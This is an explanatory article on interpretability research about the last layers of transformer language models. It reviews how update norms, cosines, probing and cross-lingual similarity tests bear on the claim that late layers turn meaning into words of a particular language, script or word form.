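# What the last layers of a transformer do, and how far hidden-state geometry can show it

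## How a layer changes the hidden state, and what it means to say what a layer does

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, and its Llama 3.1 70B has 80. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating this process, adding one token each time.

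Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have long asked whether layers at different depths of a transformer do different work. The close-to-standard answer is that the middle layers work out a meaning and the last layers mainly turn it into words of a particular language. Much of the evidence for this is geometric. It consists of the lengths of vectors, the angles between them, and how close the vector for a French sentence is to the vector for its Chinese translation at each depth. Whether these measurements can show what a layer does depends on what the layer adds to the vector and on what we mean by "does".

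### The arithmetic of a layer

A token's vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table and that holds little beyond the token's identity. The usual description of what happens next comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which calls the running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

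A layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each of which copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Tokens exchange information nowhere else. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer then works on each token separately: it expands the vector into a larger set of units, the "neurons", applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. In "pre-norm" models, a group that includes the Llama and Qwen families, each sublayer takes a normalised copy of the stream as its input but adds its output to the original. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out layer *l* in four lines:

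```
aₗ    =  Attention(Norm(hₗ))
h′ₗ   =  hₗ + aₗ
mₗ    =  MLP(Norm(h′ₗ))
hₗ₊₁  =  h′ₗ + mₗ
```

Here hₗ is the stream as it enters the layer and hₗ₊₁ the stream as it leaves. The value of the stream at one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Norm rescales a vector to a standard length, usually with a learned weight for each coordinate. The numbering of layers starts at 0, so in a model with L layers the state that leaves the last one is h_L. The model normalises this state once more and multiplies it by a final matrix W, the unembedding:

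```
logits         =  Norm(h_L) W
probabilities  =  softmax(logits)
```

W has one column for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its column with the normalised final state. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The layer update is the vector that a layer adds, attention and MLP together:

```
uₗ  =  aₗ + mₗ  =  hₗ₊₁ − hₗ
```

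This is exact, so anyone who has saved the hidden states can get every update by subtraction, without looking at a single weight. That is a large part of why geometric studies are so common: they are cheap. The usual way to compare an update with the state it modifies is cosine similarity,

```
cos(x, y)  =  (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)
```

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores length, and length matters. If the state is (10, 0) and the update is (0, 1), the cosine is 0 and the state's direction turns by less than six degrees. Add the same update to a state of (1, 0) and the cosine is still 0, but the direction turns by 45 degrees. Since the next sublayer receives a copy with its overall length normalised away, the turn is what it responds to.

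In a standard model, the last layer's output at a given token goes only to the unembedding at that same token. No attention head comes after it, so it can affect the rest of the text only through the token the model chooses. The last layer can therefore only adjust the prediction of the next token, however the model was trained. The layer below can also affect later positions through the final attention sublayer, and lower layers have more such routes. Some version of "late layers deal with output" must therefore be true, but it remains open how far down from the top this extends, and whether adjusting a prediction amounts to putting a finished meaning into words.

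### Readable, causal, algorithmic

"This layer handles language" can mean three things, which need different evidence: that one can identify the language from the layer's output, that changing the layer changes the language of the text, or that the layer performs a particular computation that chooses the language.

Reading is the easiest to test. A researcher trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover some property from the hidden states, and if it succeeds, the information is there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that later computation may not use the information an outsider can decode. They cite brain research, where experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations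 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction between "information", where activations correlate with a property, and "use", where the model draws on that correlation to do its task. Additions to the residual stream also persist, so a property that layer 3 wrote into it may still be perfectly readable after layer 30, even if layer 30 did nothing to it.

To find out what a layer causes, researchers remove a component and measure what changes (ablation), or copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another (activation patching). Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both probes and activation patching to a small 12-layer vision transformer, and the two methods disagreed. The model treats patches of an image as tokens and adds one extra token, from which the classifier takes its answer. They had trained it to count black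 shapes, which it did without error. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the patches containing shapes more than 90% of the time, but swapping those patches' hidden states between images did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the same patches, but copying a shape's hidden state from an image with two shapes into the same place in an image with one changed the model's answer from 1 to 2.

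The first result is inevitable at the last layer, because nothing after it takes input from those patches, but the second has no such explanation. We can't infer from one toy model on an artificial task how often this happens in language models, but the example does show that neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

A causal effect also does not identify an algorithm. Suppose that removing layer 30 makes a model answer a French question in English. Layer 30 may select the language, or it may only pass on a selection that layer 12 made. It is also possible that removing layer 30 gives layer 31 an input unlike anything it met in training, and layer 31 fails. Hu and colleagues describe a case of this ambiguity in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once because it disturbs circuits downstream, but permanently destroying the region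 causes only a temporary deficit. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a removed attention head, so a small effect does not prove that the head had no role.

Hu and colleagues ask for a stated operation, with predictions about which downstream quantities should change, where and when, and which should not. This corresponds to the neuroscientist David Marr's algorithmic level of explanation, as opposed to the hardware level, which for a neural network means matrix multiplications. Few studies of late layers meet this standard. A claim about late layers can hold in one of these three senses and fail in the others, so it has to be checked in each.

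### The three-phase hypothesis

The common form of the claim divides the layers into three groups. Early layers encode tokens into an internal representation, middle layers process meaning in a format that does not depend on the language of the text, and late layers decode the result back into words. The blog post *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* states the claim in nearly these terms and describes decoding as the stage that determines the specific language, script and vocabulary.

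The idea predates current models. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained transformers of the same design on different tasks and estimated how much information about the input token remained in each layer's states. In a model trained to fill in masked words, this information declined through the lower layers and rose again in the top two, a step they called token reconstruction. This closely resembles the hypothesis. But in the left-to-right model, the kind behind today's chatbots, information about the current token fell with depth while information about the next one rose, which suggests a gradual shift more than a separate decoding phase.

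The 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens, also described a gradual process, in which a "pretty good guess" at the next token forms somewhere in the middle and later layers refine it. Researchers at Anthropic gave a more specific account in 2022, while testing whether an activation function, the softmax linear unit, would make neurons easier to interpret. Many early neurons seemed to "de-tokenize", responding to a whole word that the tokeniser had cut into pieces, and late neurons often seemed to "re-tokenize". One neuron in the last layer fired on the token "st" and raised the probability of "rag", a step in spelling out "stragglers". The researchers called their account of how the layers are organised very preliminary, and it came from browsing individual neurons rather than from a systematic count.

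Two years later, the hypothesis was extended to multilingual models. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, trace this version to 2024 work by Zhao and colleagues and by Wendler and colleagues. In this version, early layers bring input in any language into a shared, English-leaning space, middle layers reason there, and final layers convert the result into the language of the answer. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how translation ability develops during training, also takes its three stages from Zhao and colleagues, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports the same three phases in Llama 3.2 1B. Other work divides the layers differently. Lad and colleagues, for example, use four stages.

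Researchers agree on the outline but disagree about what the middle layers do. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) distinguish researchers who think the middle layers reason in English from those who think they work with concepts that merely lie closer to English, the dominant language of the training data. Martins and Dunn doubt that the hidden state ever loses the language of the input. In Llama 3.2 1B, they could recover a sentence's language at every one of the 16 layers. If they are right, the late layers cannot be restoring a language that the middle layers had lost, though they might still be where it takes effect.

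### Output language, script and word form

The 2022 remark was about pieces of English words. The 2024 version is about French, Chinese and Hindi. Both go under the heading of turning meaning back into words, and the literature tends to call whatever reappears near the top of the stack "language-specific". A language feature, meaning a component of the hidden state that carries how something is said as opposed to what is said, can concern at least three things:

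- **Output language**: whether the text continues in Spanish or in Portuguese.
- **Script**: whether a Hindi sentence appears in Devanagari or in Latin letters.
- **Word form**: which string of tokens expresses the word, such as "ran" and not "run", or "rag" after "st".

English and Chinese sentences differ in all of these at once, so a difference between their hidden states cannot be attributed to any one of them. Martins and Dunn collected 70 strings that allow a better-controlled comparison. Each string, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", is a correct sentence in both Spanish and Portuguese, so script and word form are fixed while the language is undetermined.

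In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same Hindi and Arabic sentences in native script and in Latin letters. The hidden states for the two versions became easier to tell apart towards the later layers. Adding a fixed direction to the hidden states could switch the script of the model's output while largely preserving the meaning. So the late divergence that people describe as languages separating again can also occur when the language is the same and only the script differs.

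Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, raise the same problem for "language neurons", units that respond mostly to one language. They identified these units for text in its native script and for the same text in Latin letters. If the units tracked the language, the two sets should have matched. For languages that do not normally use the Latin alphabet, the overlap was typically below 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, and overlap with the units for English was close to zero. Scrambling the word order changed the sets far less. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Japanese, overlap with the original set often stayed above 0.7.

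Many supposed language neurons are therefore probably tied to script. Even that may be too specific, because respelling a sentence also changes how the tokeniser splits it, so the experiment varies script and word form together. The neuron that completes "stragglers" is good evidence about word form, but not about how a model comes to write in French.

### Where "late" begins

Studies also differ in which layers they describe. Csordás and colleagues contrast the two halves of Llama 3.1 70B and note that the last few layers behave differently from the rest of the second half. Tezuka and Inoue look for neurons that convert back into the output language in layers 21 to 32 of 32. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, describes a change near the end of the stack. It estimates, for each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which words a hidden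 state makes the model likely to say now or later. Until about 92% of the way through the stack, these words include lasting concepts that the model is reasoning with; after that, they switch to the token it is about to produce.

| Study | Model | Late layers | What marks the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | last half | size and direction of updates |
| Tezuka and Inoue | 32-layer models | last 38% | similarity of translated and unrelated sentence pairs |
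| *Copy First, Translate Later* | a 24-layer model | last third | the three-stage hypothesis, with logit-lens support |
| *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* | Qwen3.5-27B | about the last 30% | grouping of sentences by language or by topic |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about the last 8% | switch from lasting concepts to the next token |

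A layer three quarters of the way up is late in the first four rows but well inside the middle in the last. It is also unclear whether a fraction of the depth is the right unit. The Sapir-Whorf post suggests that decoding takes about 15 layers however deep the model is, which would be 42% of the 36 layers in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 16% of the 92 in Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7, though its own boundaries for Qwen3.5-27B give a figure nearer 20 layers. Some of the spread must come from the models and some from the measurements, since there is no obvious reason why the size of updates and the words a state makes most likely should change at the same layer. Two papers can therefore report opposite findings about "late layers" and both be correct, because they looked at different layers.

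## The size and direction of layer updates

Csordás and colleagues put the boundary in Llama 3.1 70B halfway up the stack because two simple measurements change there. One compares the length of a layer's update with the length of the state it modifies, and the other is the cosine between the two:

```
relative norm  =  ‖uₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖
update cosine  =  cos(uₗ, hₗ)
```

They computed both at each of the 80 layers, for whole layers and for the attention and MLP sublayers separately, and averaged the results over 10 random examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. The relative norm stays roughly steady through the first half, drops around the middle, most steeply for attention, and grows again only in the last few layers. The cosine is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then largely negative for the rest of the first half. It abruptly turns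 positive around the middle, at about the depth where the relative norm drops.

They interpret the sign by assuming that features are perpendicular directions in the stream. A cosine of zero then means that a layer writes a new feature, a negative cosine that it erases an existing one, and a positive cosine that it strengthens one. On this reading, the first half of the model mostly writes and erases features, and the second half strengthens existing ones. Their layer-skipping experiments support this reading, and they conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token prediction. This is close to the hypothesis about late layers, although neither measurement involves words or languages.

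A footnote gives two limits on what the cosine can show. First, models probably store more features than the residual stream has dimensions (superposition), so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, and writing a new feature can produce a nonzero cosine. Second, if a layer strengthens an old feature while writing a new one, the new one does not show up in the cosine.

The sample is also small, with ten problems that contain enough tokens for an average but are all the same kind of text. The paper's appendix repeats the measurements on other models. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B behave like the 70B model. In the Qwen 3 family the relative norm falls less in later layers, and in Qwen 3 32B the late layers contribute more than the early ones. Yet the cosine follows the same pattern in every model tested. So the drop in relative norm and the cosine's change of sign, which coincide in Llama,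 are separate phenomena, and an account of late layers that needs both does not cover Qwen 3 32B.

### Why later updates are relatively small

Part of the decline in relative norm would occur in a model that had learned nothing. Every sublayer in a pre-norm model takes a normalised input, so at initialisation the outputs have about the same length at every depth. The stream, meanwhile, is a running sum. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* works this out for independent updates of length 1: the squared lengths add, so after *l* layers the stream has a length of about √l. The same paper (2025) notes that a further layer would need an output of about that length to overwrite what is there. For a layer that keeps adding a vector of length 1, the consequences are

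```
relative norm  ≈  1/√l
turn           ≈  arctan(1/√l)
```

where the turn is the angle between the state before the layer and the state after it. With 10 updates already in the stream, the next one turns it by about 18 degrees. With 40 the figure is 9 degrees, and with 80 it is 6.

Training can counteract this. Csordás and colleagues point out that later layers could learn larger weights, but most developers train with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The learned scale factors in the normalisation step can also produce large outputs, and *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that models may use them this way. If updates do grow in proportion to the stream, the stream grows even faster. If every update is perpendicular to the state and has the same relative norm *r*, each layer multiplies the length of the stream by √(1 + r²), so the length grows exponentially with depth.

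The technical report on *YuLan-Mini* (2024), a small open language model, shows such growth in practice, with the variance of the hidden states rising exponentially with depth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that pre-norm states can grow exponentially across layers even under weight decay, and that a variant which also normalises each sublayer's output keeps the growth linear. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of scale, because deep blocks receive normalised inputs but have to update an ever larger stream, which makes their contribution relatively smaller.

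This accounts for the general slope in Llama 3.1 70B but not for its shape. The value of 1/√l falls smoothly, from 0.22 at layer 20 to 0.13 at layer 60, so the flat first half and sudden drop must come from training. Small relative updates are the default for late layers. The surprising part is that updates grow in proportion to the residual stream in the first half of the layers but not in most of the second. The renewed growth in the last few layers also departs from the default, so it is better evidence of something special than the low values in the layers before them.

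### The part of an update that normalisation cancels

The relative norm counts the whole update, including a part that the next sublayer never receives. One can split any update into a piece along the state and a piece perpendicular to it:

```
uₗ    =  α hₗ + pₗ           with pₗ perpendicular to hₗ
hₗ₊₁  =  (1 + α) hₗ + pₗ
```

Oh, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Residual Connections*, use this split to redesign image classifiers, and observe that the parallel piece mainly rescales the stream. In a pre-norm model the next step is a normalisation, which removes any overall rescaling. If pₗ is zero and α is greater than −1, the next sublayer receives exactly what it would have received without the update. Otherwise the turn depends on the perpendicular piece and on the new length along the old direction:

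```
tan(turn)  =  ‖pₗ‖ / ((1 + α) ‖hₗ‖)
```

An update that looks like almost pure strengthening can still turn the state nearly as much as a perpendicular update does. For example, adding (2, 1) to a state of (10, 0) gives (12, 1). The cosine between the state and the update is 0.89, yet the state turns by 4.8 degrees, compared with 5.7 degrees for the perpendicular update (0, 1). The parallel component, (2, 0), more than doubles the length of the update but slightly reduces the turn.

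The same cancellation happens just before the unembedding, so the last layer cannot make a prediction more confident by only lengthening the state. It has to change the state's direction to raise the leading token's logit.

A layer might of course strengthen one feature and leave the others alone. Such an update has a perpendicular piece, so it does have an effect, but then the sign of the cosine no longer tells us which effect. Suppose that the stream has two perpendicular features and the state is (8, 6), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) at length 1. Three updates give the following:

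| Update | Cosine with the state | New state | New state at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.8 | (10, 6) | (0.86, 0.51) |
| (0, −1.2) | −0.6 | (8, 4.8) | (0.86, 0.51) |
| (3, −4) | 0 | (11, 2) | (0.98, 0.18) |

Adding (2, 0) strengthens the first feature, and adding (0, −1.2) partly erases the second. Their cosines have opposite signs, yet the next sublayer receives the same vector in both cases. Adding (3, −4) strengthens the first feature and removes most of the second, so its cosine is zero even though it writes nothing new. These examples don't require superposition, so they raise a problem for the erase, add and strengthen reading beyond the two that Csordás and colleagues list.

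The parallel piece still affects later layers, because it changes the length of the stream. In the table, adding (2, 0) leaves a state of length 11.7, and adding (0, −1.2) leaves one of length 9.3. A later update of a given size will turn the longer state less. Several updates in a row with positive cosines therefore make the state's direction harder to change in later layers, whether or not any layer "strengthens" a feature in a useful sense.

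Oh and colleagues trained vision transformers in which each sublayer added only the part of its output perpendicular to the stream and discarded the parallel part. In a six-layer model, the cosine between the stream and the full sublayer output first dipped during training and then drifted upwards. A positive cosine can therefore develop even when the parallel part has almost no effect. These are small image classifiers, very different from Llama 3.1 70B, but the result weakens the case for inferring a function from a positive cosine.

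He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, tested the split in language models. They removed one piece or the other from the output of every MLP in Qwen3-0.6B and measured the loss, the average error in predicting the next token of web text. The loss rose by 0.12 without the parallel pieces and by 15.96 without the perpendicular ones. We should expect the second increase to be large, since MLPs without their perpendicular pieces can only stretch or shrink the stream, so removing those pieces is nearly the same as deleting all the MLPs.

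The rise of 0.12 corresponds to a perplexity about 12% higher, so the parallel pieces have some effect. Removing them from attention outputs also lowered benchmark scores in both Qwen3-1.7B and a 30-billion-parameter model. He and colleagues conclude that parallel updates in the stream carry computation from layer to layer. However, the delayed effect on length may be enough to explain the damage, because removing the parallel pieces from every layer changes how far each later update turns the state. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

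Models can also learn to work without the parallel pieces. He and colleagues trained language models from scratch with the parallel piece removed from every attention output. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 0.3 points with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.7 points with 2.7 billion.

A better summary of what a layer does to the direction of the state would be the turn itself. With *r* for the relative norm and *c* for the update cosine, it follows from the two quantities that Csordás and colleagues plot:

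```
tan(turn)  =  r √(1 − c²) / (1 + r c)
```

We have to compute the perpendicular share of an update for each token before averaging, so we can't get it from the two average curves. Not having it matters most for the last few layers, whose updates are relatively long, because we can't tell how much of the extra length reaches the output.

### Why neighbouring states look alike

Many studies compare the states before and after a layer instead of measuring the update itself. The cosine between neighbouring states is usually very high, often close to 1 in Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás and colleagues attribute the high values to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's hidden states to cluster in a narrow range of directions, but small updates are enough to produce them. For example, adding a perpendicular update of length 14 to a state of length 100 gives a state of length 101, whose cosine with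 the old one is 0.99. If the perpendicular part of an update is read as new content, this whole update is new, so a high cosine does not show that the layer did little.

The cosine also compresses differences at this end of its range. He and colleagues give an approximation that shows why:

```
cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁)  ≈  1 − ½ (‖pₗ‖ / ‖(1 + α) hₗ‖)²
```

Because of the square, halving the update in the example to a length of 7 raises the cosine only from 0.990 to 0.998. Small turns can still add up over many layers. If 40 layers in a row each add an update of 14% of the current length, perpendicular to everything already in the stream, each pair of neighbouring states has a cosine of 0.99, but the first and final states have a cosine of 0.68, an angle of 47 degrees.

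*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compares the hidden states of every pair of layers using centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity score, and condenses the results into one number. This "effective depth" is 1 if all L layers have equivalent states and L if the states are unrelated. The paper also gives a reference value for a stack in which each layer's update is unrelated to the earlier ones and has the same statistical spread. That value is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 for any number of layers and is 1.98 for an 80-layer model.

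Fifteen of the sixteen language models tested scored lower still, most by 20% to 44%. Removing the influence of a few unusually long token states brought the exception, Gemma 3 12B, in line with the others. Further checks traced most of the gap to correlations among the updates, so real layers repeat one another to some extent. But models with random weights scored almost the same as trained ones. In the nine models compared, the scores differed by at most 0.018 as a fraction of the number of layers. High similarity between states is therefore poor evidence that a trained model leaves its late layers unused, even though some pruning methods use the same kind of similarity to choose which layers to delete.

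### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

The update cosine compares a layer's update with the sum of everything below it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the updates with one another, averaging over about 100,000 tokens from WikiText. Updates of adjacent layers tend to point against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Updates of layers two or more apart are perpendicular or point in similar directions, as expected if layers simply enrich the stream. The opposition between adjacent layers appears in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

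To judge the size of a cosine of −0.2, Patrawala and colleagues compared it with what unrelated updates would give. Two random vectors in *d* dimensions have an expected cosine of zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In Llama 3.1 8B, where *d* is 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.016, so even −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. But this comparison makes the cosines look more unusual than they are, because updates do not fill the space evenly. In the layers where the pattern is most active, 500 to 800 directions hold 80% of their variance. For a stricter comparison, they paired one layer's update at one token with the next layer's update at a different token. This keeps each layer's preferred directions and breaks only the link between the two updates. The mean was −0.004 and the standard deviation 0.033, about what random vectors would give in 940 dimensions. By this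 measure, the cutoff of −0.1 is three standard deviations from the mean, and a typical value of −0.2 is six.

The same lesson applies to every cosine in this literature. A value that would be unusual if a layer used 4,096 dimensions evenly may be ordinary given the directions it does use. The second null model is a simple way to check whether this is the case.

Rejecting even the stricter null rules out only independence, which nobody expected because each layer's input includes the previous layer's update. Two further tests address where the opposition comes from. In the published checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open model, there was no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. It began to appear at 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, and then strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models went through the same progression. Models therefore learn this opposition during training,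 unlike the growth of the stream.

In the other test, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's update in the input to the next layer, from removing it to doubling it. The next layer's update opposed it more as they scaled it up, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the update, the next layer sometimes added a component in the missing direction, most strongly in early layers. So the opposition depends on the preceding update. But they scaled only that update, and a layer that damps any disturbance to its input would respond similarly.

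To see which parts of an update the next layer opposes, they computed its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The symmetric part of this matrix gives a set of directions, each with a number λ. If the input changes slightly along one of these directions, the layer adds λ times that change along the same direction. The layer therefore cancels the change when λ = −1 and increases it by half when λ = 0.5.

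They looked at the 50 directions in which the preceding update was largest. For pairs of layers that opposed each other, the values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5, which means that the next layer cancels some of what it receives and amplifies some of the rest. For other pairs, the values had one peak, at zero. The 50 directions cover only a little over 15% of the update's variance, so most of the update lies outside the comparison.

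This selectivity is also evidence against a simple explanation based on normalisation, in which a sublayer could overshoot because it has no information about the length of the stream, and the next layer could trim the excess. Trimming would shrink the whole update evenly. The pattern also persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which apply normalisation in different places. Patrawala and colleagues suggest instead that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that do not suit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only the right one. They did not test this idea, but it fits their observation that opposition is more frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation than at words such as "sustainability", and that it increases with the amount of preceding text.

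### What the opposition implies for late layers

The pattern is weaker in the last third of the stack, so the next layer is less likely to oppose an update written there. A feature found in a late update is therefore more likely to survive to the output than one found in an early update, which the next layer may cancel. This does not show that late layers turn meaning into words, because GPT-2 and Phi do not have the pattern at any depth and presumably also have to produce words at the end.

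The finding also suggests another interpretation of the negative cosines in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. The state that enters a layer contains the previous layer's update, so opposing that one update lowers the cosine with the whole state. The contribution is

```
cos(uₗ₊₁, uₗ) × ‖uₗ‖ / ‖hₗ₊₁‖
```

If the previous update is 30% as long as the state and the cosine between the two updates is −0.2, the previous update contributes −0.06 to the cosine between the current update and the state. An average update-state cosine slightly below zero may therefore mean only that each layer undoes part of the previous layer's update, not that it removes older features. The opposition is most frequent at numbers and punctuation, which are common in GSM8K problems, so the choice of text may have made the effect stronger.

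By the same arithmetic, the update cosine should rise wherever the opposition fades, even if no layer begins to strengthen anything. The change of sign that marks the start of the "late layers" could therefore come partly from the end of a process in the earlier layers.

### The same measurements in other models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, located the change of sign in twelve models of the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on three sets of text: everyday sentence completion, GSM8K and competition mathematics. The sign changed between 56% and 75% of the way up the layers in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and text, and at 43% in the other. This fraction varied little with model size or extra training on long chains of reasoning, but it sometimes varied with the text. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct,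 the sign changed at layer 16 on sentence completion and at layer 20 on GSM8K.

They also used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier layer, to record when the model's final top five tokens became visible in the intermediate states. Their threshold was an overlap of 0.3 with the final top five, which the models crossed only 86% to 97% of the way through their layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, the cosine changed sign at layer 46 on GSM8K and the overlap passed the threshold at layer 59. Csordás and colleagues had placed the change of sign in Llama 3.1 70B at the depth where the prediction begins to settle. A fixed threshold will be crossed later than the first signs of settling, but a gap of 13 layers is too large for the change of sign to be a good marker of where the final tokens become visible in Qwen2.5.

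The broadest replication is in an appendix to Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* They had models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families infer how two people were related from short stories about relatives. In most models, later layers made smaller updates relative to the residual stream, and these updates pointed increasingly along it, after being nearly perpendicular to it in the middle layers. The main exception was Phi-1, in which the cosine between the updates and the stream seemed to show the opposite trend.

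Phi-1.5 has the same number of layers (24) and parameters (1.3 billion) as Phi-1, and Curth and colleagues mention no reversal in it, so training is a more likely cause than the number or size of the layers. Microsoft trained Phi-1 mainly on Python code, and stories about families are unusual input for it. Whatever the cause, not every transformer needs a rising cosine to produce text.

Curth and colleagues left the first quarter of the layers and the final layer out of their appendix plots because the updates there are so large that they would hide the differences between the other layers. The large final update agrees with the renewed growth that Csordás and colleagues saw, but Curth and colleagues don't report its direction. They consider these metrics harder to interpret than the logit lens or activation patching.

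The end of the opposition between adjacent layers does not fully explain the rise in the update cosine, because GPT-2 and most Phi models show the rise even though Patrawala and colleagues found no opposition in either family. Fading opposition may contribute to the change of sign in Llama and Qwen, but something else must push late updates towards the direction of the stream. This could be useful strengthening of features or a by-product of training, like the unused parallel pieces in the vision transformers, and the cosine is the same in both cases.

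## Comparing hidden states across sentences, languages and models

Update norms and cosines describe how one token's hidden state changes through the stack. Another approach is to give a model sentences that differ in a known way, such as language or topic, and record which of them have similar hidden states at each depth. If late layers put a shared meaning into the words of a particular language, the hidden states of translations should be similar in the middle of the stack and diverge near the top.

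### Sixty-four sentences in eight languages

In March 2026 the blogger David Noel Ng published a test of this kind in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* The test uses eight sentences, one each on science, poetry, history, cooking, law, medicine, sports and economics, all written in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Russian and Hindi. Ng ran all 64 versions through four large open models (Qwen3.5-27B, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B) and computed the cosine between hidden states for each of the 2,016 pairs at every layer. Of these pairs, 224 have the same content in different languages, 224 have different content in the same language, and 1,568 differ in both.

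Ng also centred the states by subtracting the layer's average state from each one before taking cosines. In the centred plots for the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, the similarities fluctuate wildly up to layer 5. From about layer 10 to layer 45, translations are closer to each other than sentences in the same language are. After that, similarity across languages falls and the sentences group by language again. The other three models show the same broad pattern, and Ng calls its three parts encoding, reasoning and decoding.

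For Qwen3.5-27B, Ng reports a mean similarity of 0.902 for the same content in different languages, 0.891 for different content in the same language, and 0.829 for pairs that share neither. Ng calls these figures centred, but they are almost certainly raw cosines. Centred vectors add up to zero, so their cosines average about zero unless a few vectors are far longer than the rest, and these figures average 0.84. They are also close to the raw values of 0.920, 0.882 and 0.835 from Ng's earlier post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, for two English and two Chinese sentences in the same model.

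We can estimate what centring would do to them. Suppose that the three means describe a single layer, that all the states have the same length, and that no sentence stands out from the others. Then

```
centred cosine  ≈  (s − g) / (1 − g)
```

where *s* is the raw mean for one type of pair and *g* is the average of all 64 × 64 cosines, including each sentence with itself. Here *g* is 0.846.

| Pairs | Number | Reported mean | Estimate after centring |
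|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, different language | 224 | 0.902 | 0.36 |
| Same language, different content | 224 | 0.891 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 1,568 | 0.829 | −0.11 |

The gap between the first two rows grows from 0.011 to 0.07 although the data are the same, so its size means little by itself. Comparing both rows with the third is more useful. Sharing content raises the raw mean by 0.073 and sharing a language raises it by 0.062, so on these figures language matters about 85% as much as content. That is hard to reconcile with Ng's remark that language identity has "almost vanished" in the middle layers. However, the means probably average over all layers, including the early and late ones where language dominates, so content's lead may be larger in the middle layers. Ng gives no error estimate for the means, and the 224 pairs in each group come from only eight topics and eight languages.

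Whether translations or same-language pairs are more similar also depends on the sentences chosen. A line of verse about the moon and a rule of contract law differ in genre and vocabulary as well as in topic. Same-language pairs would have been more alike if all eight sentences had been about cooking, and translations would have been more alike with Spanish and Portuguese in place of Korean and Hindi. Ng's second test expresses each of 12 topics, such as kinetic energy and compound interest, as an English sentence, a Python function and a LaTeX formula. Same-topic pairs are more similar than same-format pairs only from about layer 27 to layer 33, and only slightly, so the apparent length of the middle phase depends at least partly on how different the formats look.

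With so few sentences, small flaws matter too. The French sentences have no accents ("photosynthese" for "photosynthèse"), which changes how the tokeniser splits them. Ng calls the dataset a proof of concept, and in an online discussion of *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* described the post as a draft not ready to publish.

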